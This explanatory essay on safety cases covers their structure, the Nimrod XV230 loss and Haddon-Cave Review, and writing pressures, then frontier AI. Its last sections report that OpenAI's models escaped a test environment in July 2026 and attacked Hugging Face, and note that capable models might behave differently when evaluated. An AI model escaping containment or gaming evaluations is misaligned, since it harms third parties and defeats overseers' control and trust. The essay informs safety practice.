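# How the writing of safety cases goes wrong, and how errors are prevented and caught

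## What a safety case is and how one is written

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The system might be a nuclear reactor, an aircraft, a hospital device or an AI model. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to start up a plant or release a product, and whoever makes the decision relies on it. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, began to adopt them in the mid-2020s.

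*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides the definition into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective defines "safe enough". It can be a number, and the paper's example is a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. British regulators more often ask that each risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning the operator keeps adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, so a case for a pump on a hospital ward does not cover the same pump in an ambulance.

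A safety case resembles several more familiar documents. A risk assessment estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. A test report records what happened when someone ran the system under stated conditions, and a compliance checklist shows that the developer followed a set of rules. Any of these can serve as evidence in a safety case, but none contains the argument that, given what the developer did and found, the system is safe enough in its setting. Buhl and colleagues insist that this argument be about outcomes. A developer can use the best tests available, truthfully report that, and still have a dangerous system.

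The meaning of "safety case" varies. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation wrote for its inspectors, uses the term for the whole set of documents with which an operator demonstrates safety. Inspectors should still find a clear trail through those documents from claims to arguments to evidence, since without one a large volume of paperwork can be mistaken for an argument.

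### Where the practice came from

Histories of the safety case usually name three British accidents, as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) does: the reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. The safety case developed from these accidents less directly than the list suggests. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces its underlying principles to Lord Robens's inquiry, which reported in 1972 and was a planned review of workplace safety rather than a response to a particular disaster. Under these principles, those who create a risk should control it, and the law should set goals and let them choose how to meet those goals. Nuclear plants already needed a licence under an Act of 1965, and one of the standard licence conditions requires an adequate safety case.

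A poorly executed modification at Flixborough let several tonnes of cyclohexane escape, and the explosion killed 28 people. A committee of experts then proposed that operators of hazardous sites identify their major hazards, control them and prepare to limit the damage. A toxic release at Seveso in Italy in 1976 prompted a similar European directive, and from 1984 British regulations required manufacturers to write a safety report on each hazardous site.

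None of this applied to offshore oil before 6 July 1988, when an explosion in Piper Alpha's gas compression module started fires that destroyed the platform. The disaster killed 167 men. Hansard (1990), the record of debates in the British parliament, contains the minister's summary of the findings of Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry. Cullen concluded that senior managers at Occidental, the operator, had been too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained. Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found faults, some of which led to prosecutions, but Cullen thought the system gave too little weight to auditing how the company managed safety.

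*Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first of Cullen's 106 recommendations, that regulation should oblige the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. The operator had to show that its safety management system was adequate, that it had the potential major hazards under control, and that people on board would have a temporary refuge and a safe way off. No new installation was to start work until the regulator had accepted its case. Operators would also audit their own safety management, and the regulator would review the audits. *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reports that, before this, a single set of rigid rules, enforced by inspectors, had applied to every installation. Cullen's scheme required each operator to work out what could go wrong on its own platform and defend its conclusions,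 where previously it had only to meet the rules.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers commonly draw a safety case as a diagram of boxes and arrows. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that links the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, to the claim they support.

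Hawkins uses an infusion pump, a device that gives patients controlled doses of insulin, to show how the boxes fit together. Cut down to six boxes, and with an invented test result, the pump's case looks like this:

| Kind of box | Content |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | The infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use. |
| Argument | The hazard log lists every credible hazard of the pump, so if the risk from each is as low as reasonably practicable, the pump is adequately safe. |
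| Claim | The risk of low blood sugar from too much insulin is as low as reasonably practicable. |
| Claim | The risk of high blood sugar from too little insulin is as low as reasonably practicable. |
| Claim | The risk of infection from using the pump is as low as reasonably practicable. |
| Evidence | In 200 simulated faults that would have caused an overdose, the pump cut off delivery every time. |

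The top-level claim is the statement about safety that the case is meant to establish. The case here falls far short of establishing it, because the test result covers only low blood sugar and there is no evidence about high blood sugar or infection. Drawing the boxes makes that gap easy to see, which is much of the reason for drawing them.

The evidence in a finished safety case makes its claims more likely but doesn't prove them, and a new fact can always undermine them. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt one of the case's claims, pieces of evidence or inferences. Suppose a hospital reports that one of these pumps, in normal use, gave a patient several times the set dose. The report is direct evidence against the claim about low blood sugar, and Hawkins calls such a challenge a rebuttal. Now suppose the 200 tests ran on a prototype with older software. The claim may still be true,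 but the tests no longer give much reason to believe it. This is an undercutting challenge, because it weakens the link between the evidence and the claim.

A more awkward defeater in Hawkins's own example is that the hazard log omits allergy, although experience with earlier infusion pumps shows that some patients react to the materials. The argument depends on the log being complete, so it would fail even if every dosing test succeeded.

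Hawkins distinguishes five ways to answer a defeater. The simplest is to show that it is mistaken. For example, if the defeater is that users may modify the pump, the author can cite tests which prove the pump tamper-proof. The second is to change the pump or the argument. The third, for doubts about a document, is to add an argument for trusting it, for instance by showing that qualified engineers wrote and checked the design description. The fourth, for doubts about use, is an operational argument, in which training and regular audits would have to show that patients and nurses follow the user's guide. The fifth is to monitor the pump in service for signs of trouble. Some of the evidence from training, audits and monitoring does not yet exist when someone approves the case.

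### The steps and the people

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe how engineers traditionally build safety into critical systems such as aircraft flight control, from a description of the surroundings to the finished safety case. With review, approval and operation added, the order is roughly this:

1. Set the scope. The developer describes the system, what it should do, and the surroundings in which it will do it. For an autopilot the surroundings include the airframe, the weather and the sensors with their failure rates.

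2. Find the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm, such as an aircraft pitching down without a command. Safety engineers look for hazards together with the people who operate and maintain the equipment, since, as Wilkinson argues, the workforce knows what happens in practice and why. They keep the results in the hazard log, a running record of each hazard, its assessed risk, its controls and whether it is resolved.

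3. Choose controls. Designers remove each hazard or limit its effects, and then check that the controls have not added new ones. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system in an electronics bay, which can itself fail in dangerous ways.

4. Gather evidence. Test engineers and analysts establish whether the system, as built, meets its safety requirements. They run tests, review code, make calculations and collect records from service.

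5. Write the argument. The author, who may be an employee or an outside consultant, states the top-level claim, defines its terms, chooses a way to break it into smaller claims, and repeats this until each claim rests on evidence. Hawkins takes that procedure from Tim Kelly of the University of York and adds a rule: after each level, stop and look for defeaters before going further.

6. Review the case. People who did not write it look for defeaters that the authors missed. Hawkins counts colleagues in the same organisation as independent if they took no part in the writing. A stricter standard, and a better one, also requires that they not answer to those who did.

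7. Decide. A senior manager weighs the case and the review and decides whether to accept the residual risk, the risk that remains after all controls. In a regulated industry the regulator must agree too. Under the British offshore rules an accepted case then binds the operator, which commits an offence if it runs the installation in any other way.

8. Operate and revise. Operators watch for events that contradict the case, and engineers reopen it when the equipment or its use changes. Until they have dealt with the problem, they may have to restrict the system or shut it down.

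In practice, projects repeatedly return to earlier steps. A test can expose a hazard that nobody had logged, and then the designers have to choose new controls and the author has to rewrite part of the argument. ONR expects a valid case for every stage of a nuclear plant's life. At the design concept stage, the case consists largely of intentions and principles, and the detailed analysis comes later.

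It helps to start a safety case early, because authors who begin after the design is finished can do little to change it. Wilkinson holds that the improvements people make while preparing a case are worth more than the document. While preparing its case, one offshore operator noticed excessive lengths of pressure relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on modifications. Another, anticipating the new regulations, moved its living quarters to a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge. It based that length on the predicted effects of a failure in a riser, one of the pipes that carry oil or gas up from the seabed. Wilkinson was an offshore safety official and picked these examples as successes, so they are evidence of what the process can achieve, but not of how often it does.

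### Safety cases for frontier AI

AI developers' safety cases grew out of their safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that set out which capabilities would be dangerous and what safeguards each would require. A safety case addresses these dangers for one model in one deployment. Buhl and colleagues describe four lines of argument. An inability case argues that the model lacks the capability needed to cause the harm. A control case argues that measures around the model would prevent the harm, and a trustworthiness case argues that the model could cause the harm but reliably does not. A deference case relies on the judgment of other AI systems that have checked the model. Developers began with inability cases because they already tested for dangerous capabilities, but an inability case no longer holds once a model gains the capability. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues found no well-established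 methods for supporting the other three. Since then, Google DeepMind has produced a safety case that reviewers have examined, and OpenAI issued guidelines in 2026.

Aircraft engineers can draw on decades of accident and failure data, but a new AI model has no long operating record, and nobody understands its inner workings well enough to trace a behaviour to a part. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. If a company builds on another firm's model, the supplier may also change that model after the safety case is approved. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the developer of a general-purpose model often cannot know where customers will use it, so even the first steps of describing the surroundings and finding the hazards are hard. Test results also need extra care, because a sufficiently capable model might behave differently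 when it is being evaluated.

### False conclusions and faulty processes

A safety case can reach a false conclusion, such as that the pump is adequately safe when it is not. The process that produced the case can also contain errors. For example, the team might skip a class of hazards, test the wrong version of the software, or let the author pick the reviewer. Such errors make a false conclusion more likely but don't guarantee one. If the pump's makers forgot about allergies but happened to choose a material that harms nobody, their conclusion is true even though their process failed, and the same oversight may lead them to a false conclusion about the next pump. Wilkinson reports that British regulators saw poor safety cases from well-managed installations as well as flattering ones from bad installations.

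The distinction affects how an error should be repaired. Hawkins's immediate response to the missing allergy hazard is to add it to the log. This fixes the omission but doesn't explain why the log lacked a hazard already known from earlier pumps. Until someone finds out why, there is reason to distrust the rest of the log. Hawkins therefore also asks for an argument about how the team compiled the log and a way for users to report new hazards.

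People can look for process errors before an accident happens. A reviewer may not be able to tell whether a reactor will fail, but can still find out whether the engineers ever spoke to the maintenance crew. On where to look, Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accidents in modern aviation have come from failures to verify that a system meets its safety requirements; the failures lie in checking that those requirements deal with all the hazards. They offer this as a summary of the industry's record and do not give the data behind it.

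Fire destroyed a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The dangerous design was decades older than the safety case, but the people who wrote the case had missed the best opportunity to find the danger, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a talk to nuclear engineers (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

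## The Nimrod safety case and the loss of the aircraft

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft, a military version of the Comet airliner. Nimrod XV230, the first to enter service with the Royal Air Force (RAF), had been flying for almost 37 years when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) had completed a safety case which concluded that the Nimrod was acceptably safe. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to investigate, and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

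Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. He concludes that careful authors would have found the fire risk, someone would then have dealt with it, and XV230 would not have been lost.

### The fire

XV230 had just taken on fuel from a TriStar tanker, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Eleven minutes after refuelling, the crew reported warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire breached the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, sent a mayday call and turned towards Kandahar, but they had no chance of controlling the fire. It had started in a part of the lower fuselage that nobody could reach in flight and that had no automatic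 fire suppression, as Haddon-Cave explained in his 2017 talk.

The heat came from the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut down and restart engines in flight. Haddon-Cave puts the duct's temperature at 400 degrees. According to SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, the duct ran close to fuel pipes through the bottom of a compartment by the No. 7 fuel tank. Engineers called the compartment a dry bay because it was not meant to hold fuel, but leaked fuel could collect there.

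Manufacturers created the danger in three stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. In about 1979 British Aerospace connected it to an additional cooling system, which put more hot pipework in the bay. In about 1989 British Aerospace installed permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling, which gave fuel another way to escape. When the aircraft was lost, the oldest part of the flaw had been present for about 37 years and the newest for about 17.

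Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could study it, so the RAF's Board of Inquiry worked from photographs and recovered recording equipment. Haddon-Cave thought the most likely source of the fuel was an overflow during refuelling. His second candidate was a leaking pipe coupling, and his third, much less likely, was a coupling damaged by a failure of the duct. The coroner reached a different view, which Haddon-Cave rejected. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports that BAE Systems, the successor to both manufacturers, said the cause "will never finally be determined". This uncertainty has only a limited effect on how the safety case should be judged, because all three of Haddon-Cave's explanations involve fuel meeting hot pipework in the same bay, and a competent study of that bay would have found the danger whichever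 of them is right.

### How BAE, QinetiQ and the MOD produced the case

New regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, but work on the Nimrod's had already begun. According to the Review, quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000.

In his 2017 talk, Haddon-Cave dated the case to 2004–05 and said that the MOD had outsourced it entirely to the manufacturer, BAE. According to the Review's executive summary, however, BAE carried out only the first two phases. The MOD's own Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed support for the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser throughout. This matters because the MOD's team, not BAE, gave the fatal hazard its final rating.

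BAE listed a fire caused by the duct as Hazard H73 in the hazard log, but its staff never assessed it properly. When they handed over their work, H73 was still "Open" (unresolved) and "Unclassified" (without a risk rating). They had left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified. For many of the open hazards, BAE only vaguely recommended further work. Haddon-Cave also found errors of fact and analysis throughout, which he attributed to poor planning and rushed work.

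The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its home base, RAF Kinloss in Scotland, took no part in this, and very few of them knew that the safety case existed.

At hand-over meetings in 2004, BAE's representatives gave the MOD and QinetiQ the impression that they had finished the task properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that they had deliberately kept quiet about how many hazards remained open and unclassified. In his talk, he said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon. The MOD and QinetiQ did not have to rely on what BAE told them, because they could have read its reports.

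QinetiQ's staff had not read any of BAE's reports. They had never settled what an independent adviser should do, and the company sent someone to the critical meeting without briefing them adequately. Its representatives asked no searching questions there and later signed off BAE's work, although the regulations did not allow sign-off on that basis. The rules for choosing an independent reviewer would not have helped much, because QinetiQ was already separate from BAE but did not review the work.

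The MOD's project team, the customer, did little better. It put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case without adequate supervision. It failed to follow its own safety management plan or to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the case, and nobody on the team read BAE's reports carefully. The Review described the MOD's monitoring of its contractor as the "antonym of intelligent" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*).

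After accepting BAE's work, the team had to rate the hazards that BAE had left unresolved. It rated H73 "Tolerable". An explosion in flight would clearly be catastrophic, so the rating depended on the estimate of likelihood. According to a news report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, the team's former leader, George Baber, told the coroner's inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". He admitted that the grade should have been higher and that the hazard had warranted further action.

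In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which gave the team new evidence about the likelihood of H73. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call". It happened about four months before the safety case was complete, so the team had time to look at H73 again.

Haddon-Cave's claim that a good safety case would have saved XV230 is hard to prove, because it depends on what the Ministry of Defence would have done with a different rating. But hazard H73 was already in the hazard log, so finding it took no unusual insight. Precautions were also available, such as ending air-to-air refuelling of Nimrods, which the Ministry had done by the time the Review came out.

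BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised. It said it had already learned from the mistakes in its safety review and changed its practices.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to fill in, and open hazards as incomplete forms.

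The long service record gave the belief some support, but such a record is weak evidence about a rare event. The Nimrods had also changed since they built up that record. By 2004 they were older, were flying more intensively over Iraq and Afghanistan, and carried permanent refuelling equipment, which British Aerospace had added only in about 1989. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had given some warning, but they had become so familiar that they no longer alarmed anyone.

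*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the Review's chapter on the MOD as an organisation, describes the pressure on the project team. Between 2000 and 2005 the MOD's logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20%. Successive reorganisations abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and ended full airworthiness audits. Baber said he sometimes lacked supervision, and felt "abandoned" when the MOD removed a layer of senior officers above him from the chain of responsibility for airworthiness. He and a colleague gave much of their attention to savings and reorganisation, and too little to the safety case. Haddon-Cave thought this partly explained their failures but did not excuse them.

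He called the result "paper safety", meaning documentation that asserts safety without improving or truly examining it. He thought it was worse than useless because it gave people false confidence. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* notes that he judged the Nimrod case virtually worthless as a safety tool.

### The twelve shortcomings

The Review lists twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general, and Haddon-Cave repeated them to the nuclear engineers. Four concern the documents, which were too long, partly because a thick report helped justify the consultant's invoice, and were written in obscure language. They also cost too much for the risks they covered and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

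The MOD's project teams routinely outsourced the writing of safety cases to consultants, some of whom had never examined the type of aircraft. Operators and maintainers contributed little or nothing. Haddon-Cave reports that secretaries at consulting firms prepared some of the safety cases, because the format was so repetitive that the job hardly needed an engineer.

For older aircraft, the authors often did what he called archaeology, digging out and compiling decades-old design documents. They described the aircraft as designed and ignored wear and deterioration. Many wrote only to comply with a regulation. They set out to show that the aircraft was safe instead of asking why it might not be, which made the conclusion a self-fulfilling prophecy. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has made a similar criticism of safety cases in general.

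The last two shortcomings arose after a case was written. Auditors checked whether the case had followed the right process, but not whether its content was correct. The case then sat on a shelf or in a database that front-line staff could not easily reach, and nobody used it to track hazards.

These are one investigator's judgments, and he doesn't say how many military safety cases had each fault. But Lord Cullen had heard similar criticisms in his inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Executives told Cullen they were surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. This is testimony rather than measurement, but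 it came from a different industry, and Cullen reported it in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod case began.

### Risk Cases

Haddon-Cave considered safety cases invaluable when people used them properly. He wanted to keep them but rename them "Risk Cases", to remind authors that they were managing risk and not assuming safety. Each type of aircraft would have a single concise case, backed by a single risk register and maintained for as long as the type was in service. The regulator and the armed services would write the cases themselves, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. The cases should also be "SHAPED": succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

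He shared several concerns about old aircraft with John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York. They thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that someone should have written when the aircraft was new. They thought it better to start from how people operate the aircraft now, find the hazards and decide which controls are inadequate. The case should then argue that "the risks are controlled", and point out where they are not, because no aircraft is absolutely safe. An author working this way would find it hard to leave H73 open, because an uncontrolled risk would directly contradict the claim.

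The Nimrod evidence supports some of these proposals better than others. Bringing the work in-house would not have been enough, because the MOD's own team rated H73 as tolerable. The argument for involving operators is stronger, because neither BAE nor the MOD's team made proper use of the people at Kinloss, but nobody can know whether a maintainer would have objected to the rating. Asking the regulator to own the case also creates a difficulty, because someone else would then have to review it independently.

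### What the MOD changed

The Defence Secretary responded in December 2009 with a statement covering a new military aviation authority, changes to the management of airworthiness, and the MOD's relationship with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), began work on 1 April 2010. It later reported that the government had accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations, 62 in full and 18 in principle (MAA, 2014).

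"Risk Case" was one of the four proposals it rejected. The other three would have given the new authority the job of releasing aircraft to service, created a professional body for safety experts, and renamed a senior post. In a statement that month, Haddon-Cave welcomed the response and singled out the independent authority and the new system of "duty holders", senior officers who are personally answerable for the safety of the aircraft under their command. He also welcomed a new approach to safety cases, although they would keep their old name. The Ministry of Defence still uses the term "safety cases" in a procedure that it brought into force in July 2024.

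Other changes more directly affect how people write safety cases. *MASSC Issue 3*, the military manual on safety cases for aircraft, uses the Nimrod case to teach authors common pitfalls. Guidance from AAPWG, a military working group on ageing aircraft, advises that any aircraft which has been modified or has served for some time will probably need a zonal hazard analysis of the whole airframe. In this analysis, engineers examine how the contents of each compartment could affect each other, which makes it suitable for a bay containing fuel pipes and a hot duct.

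The MAA External Audit Panel later checked the reforms. Its *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* lists each recommendation with the minister's 2009 response, the authority's 2012 update and the panel's own comments. This is a good way to find out whether the MOD kept its promises. Someone would have to compare the hazards identified in the new safety cases with those the old ones missed to judge whether the new ones are better.

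### The dispute over the Review

Haddon-Cave traced the MOD's decline to the Strategic Defence Review of 1998, the government plan that began the cuts and reorganisations. A group of critics, writing mostly on campaign websites and aviation forums, believe that the decline started much earlier and that he blamed the wrong people. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings* accuses him of disregarding evidence of systemic failures since the mid-1980s. It argues that by starting in 1998 he condemned officers who had inherited the problem and praised some who had presided over it. It defends Baber and General Sir Sam Cowan, head of defence logistics from 1999 to 2002, and says that the people Haddon-Cave named had no right of reply.

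Much of the critics' evidence concerns other aircraft. *The catalogue of lies* cites CHART, an RAF airworthiness review of its Chinook helicopters, and alleges that in December 1992 a senior officer threatened to dismiss civilian staff who were reporting the same kind of failure, under a policy of "savings at the expense of safety". According to a post in the forum thread *Haddon-Cave, Airworthiness, Sea King et al (merged)*, the MOD's head of procurement ruled in 1998 that a project manager could declare a job complete and pay the contractor in full even if the test centre at Boscombe Down had advised that the aircraft was not functionally safe. On the Nimrod itself, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* argues that someone should have been maintaining a safety case continuously, and that Baber should have inherited it when he took over.

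The critics are advocates, and a website is not enough support for their allegations about individuals. But Haddon-Cave's own evidence partly supports them on the dates. His chapter on the MOD quotes an official review of the Nimrod fleet from July 1998, which found too few staff, declining experience and poor morale. The review endorsed the findings of flight safety surveys from the previous two years. The budget cuts that Haddon-Cave lists began in 2000, so they cannot have caused those conditions, although they may well have made them worse. Officials dismissed the 1998 report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment", which suggests that the habit of ignoring operators was also older than the cuts.

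SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review* quotes Haddon-Cave as saying that he named people in the Review only where it was "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest". He judged whether they were to blame by what could reasonably have been expected of them at the time, given their rank and role, so a person could fall short even if they had inherited most of the problem.

Even if the critics are right, between 2001 and 2005 BAE still left H73 open and QinetiQ still signed without reading. But if the MOD was already neglecting airworthiness in the 1980s, the remedy is probably different, because restoring the budgets and posts of 1997 would not have fixed the neglect. And if nobody had maintained a safety case in earlier decades, BAE's authors started with a serious handicap, because they had to reconstruct 30 years of design decisions from old documents.

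### Where each error entered

People had several chances to correct the error over H73. QinetiQ's staff could have found it by reading the reports, and the project team could have found it by counting the open entries in the log. These checks were less independent than they seemed, because the people responsible for them all assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

| Step | Error in the Nimrod case |
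|---|---|
| Set the scope | The authors relied on a 30-year flying record and did not ask the crews and maintainers at Kinloss how they used the aircraft. |
| Find the hazards | BAE listed the duct fire but did not assess it properly. Nobody recognised the danger that air-to-air refuelling had added. |
| Choose controls | Nobody dealt with the lack of fire suppression in the bay. |
| Gather evidence | For many open hazards, BAE recommended further work instead of supplying evidence that the risk was under control. |
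| Write the argument | The case concluded that the aircraft was safe, although BAE had left 40% of the hazards open and the MOD's team had no sound basis for its later ratings. |
| Review the case | QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading the reports. |
| Decide | The MOD's team accepted the work without checking it, then rated H73 as tolerable. |
| Operate and revise | The MOD's team did not correct the rating after the duct ruptured on XV227, and few people at Kinloss knew there was a safety case to correct. |

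## Who writes the case, when, and under what pressure

BAE's engineers began the Nimrod safety case about 30 years after the aircraft entered service. They rushed the work and handed it to a project team that was preoccupied with budget cuts. These conditions made it less likely that anyone would think hard about the aircraft's fuel or hot pipes. Late starts, deadlines, outsourcing and sheer length can weaken any safety case in the same way, including one for an AI model.

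### Late starts and fixed dates

If the drawings of a new aircraft show a fuel pipe beside a hot duct, a designer can move the pipe by redrawing it. Once the factory has built the aircraft, moving the pipe is expensive, so whoever writes the safety case looks for reasons to leave it where it is: leaks are rare, mechanics inspect the couplings, no aircraft has caught fire so far. Some of these reasons may be good, but the writer now needs one of them to be good because there is no other affordable way to finish.

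It is hard to establish how early companies usually start the safety case. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine people who worked on software for cars, railways, medical devices and aircraft. Seven advised starting the case early and updating it often. One described an aerospace project whose team began at the concept phase and traced each item from there through to the test reports. In the researchers' judgment, which they don't support with a count, companies rarely integrate the case early, although experts have repeatedly recommended it. The researchers sent 45 invitations to get their nine participants, who may well care more about safety cases than most engineers do.

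A release date does the most harm at the end of a project. If the date cannot move, the remaining analysis has to shrink to fit. A three-week test is cut to one week, and reviewers get the document a few days before the launch meeting. Hazards that are still open need a rating by then, and a rating of "tolerable" lets the launch go ahead. The last tests are the easiest to cut, although they are often the only ones run on the finished system.

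Cheng and colleagues interviewed nine people and identified seven kinds of difficulty, none of which concerns release dates or outsourcing. Nine interviews are too few to tell us much about how common either problem is. Inquiries such as Haddon-Cave's and people who have worked to release dates provide better evidence.

### Consultants and long documents

Companies have an understandable reason to hire consultants. Cheng and colleagues found that practitioners thought writing a convincing argument took special skill and long experience. Because companies keep their safety cases confidential, newcomers have few real examples to learn from. A consultant can supply the skill but may not know how the site runs day to day, for example that the night shift props open a fire door. The operator's staff also miss what they would have learned by doing the analysis. And a customer who has bought a safety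 case may not read it, as happened with the Nimrod.

Keeping the work in-house does not solve this problem if only one department takes part. Seven of the nine participants recommended involving several groups, including external reviewers. One of them, a senior software engineer, wanted people who were not software developers to discuss and agree on the case.

The interviews give clearer evidence of excessive length than of any other problem. Participants rated each difficulty from 1 to 5, and navigating and understanding a large safety case had the highest average. In a very long case, each specialist tends to read one chapter, so nobody notices if the maintenance chapter is based on monthly inspections and the staffing chapter provides for two a year. Length also makes a case harder to update, and keeping up with software changes had the second-highest average.

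Diagrams help only up to a point, because one with several hundred boxes is as hard to follow as a thick report. One safety analyst used small diagrams surrounded by text and tables explaining why each box was there. Five of the nine recommended a mixture like this. Two assessors from a US certifying agency said that cases prepared with dedicated software were usually easier to review.

### Stages, owners and gates

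British nuclear operators avoid starting the safety case late by writing it in stages. They write a preliminary report at the concept stage, then a pre-construction report, which has to show that the detailed design can meet the plant's safety principles before anyone pours concrete. Later reports cover commissioning and operation, when engineers can replace predictions with measurements. For example, if the pre-construction report assumed that a backup pump would start within ten seconds, the commissioning team can time it.

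Ministry of Defence guidance similarly divides a project into concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, service and disposal stages, and the project team reports on the state of the safety case at major milestones.

A weakness of staging is that the operator commits more money after each approval, and may have spent billions on the design by the time a later report exposes a serious flaw. Regulators therefore combine stages with gates, which a project cannot pass until someone has accepted the case so far. Under the standard conditions of a British nuclear licence, ONR can divide construction and commissioning into stages and forbid the operator to start the next stage without its consent.

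A manager in a hurry can launch with an unfinished safety case unless the launch requires an approved one. That requirement gives the manager a reason to fund the analysis, because an unfinished case would delay the launch. It also gives the manager a reason to pressure whoever approves the case, so the approver should not be someone who loses out if the launch is delayed, and the approval criteria should be settled before anyone knows the results.

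Licence conditions also require nuclear operators to classify modifications by their importance to safety. A new door needs far less analysis than a new shutdown system, and scaling the effort to match keeps the safety case shorter and leaves more time for the dangerous items. The classification itself needs checking, because engineers will hardly look again at a change wrongly marked as minor.

ONR expects operators to own their safety cases even when contractors draft them. An operator must be an "intelligent customer", with enough expertise among its own staff to specify the work, understand the result and reject it if it is poor. The Safety Case Forum, through which British nuclear operators share good practice, has published a guide to length and readability called *Right First Time Safety Cases: How to Write a Usable Safety Case*. It encourages writers to work out who will use the case,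 and for what, before writing it. A control-room operator, for example, mainly needs to know which limits not to cross and what to do if they are crossed.

Most of the evidence that these measures work consists of examples like those Wilkinson gathered offshore, where individual operators improved specific platforms while preparing a case. These examples show that early analysis can change a design, but they do not separate the effect of the gate from that of the analysis.

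### Moving the gate into training

An AI developer settles most of a model's behaviour during training, so a safety case begun just before release starts late. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to the decision to deploy a system, and developers' early checks mostly came at that point. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, adopted in 2025, required safeguards before deployment for a model that reached the "High" level of dangerous capability. It required them during development as well only at the higher "Critical" level. The processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models it has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally.

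In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A safety check at release could not have prevented this, because the models were still in testing.

The following month OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company first wanted evidence from smaller runs about the model's behaviour and the company's own safeguards. This resembles the nuclear practice of proving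 a design in steps before building at full scale. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that however long it took to meet OpenAI's new safety requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

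### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

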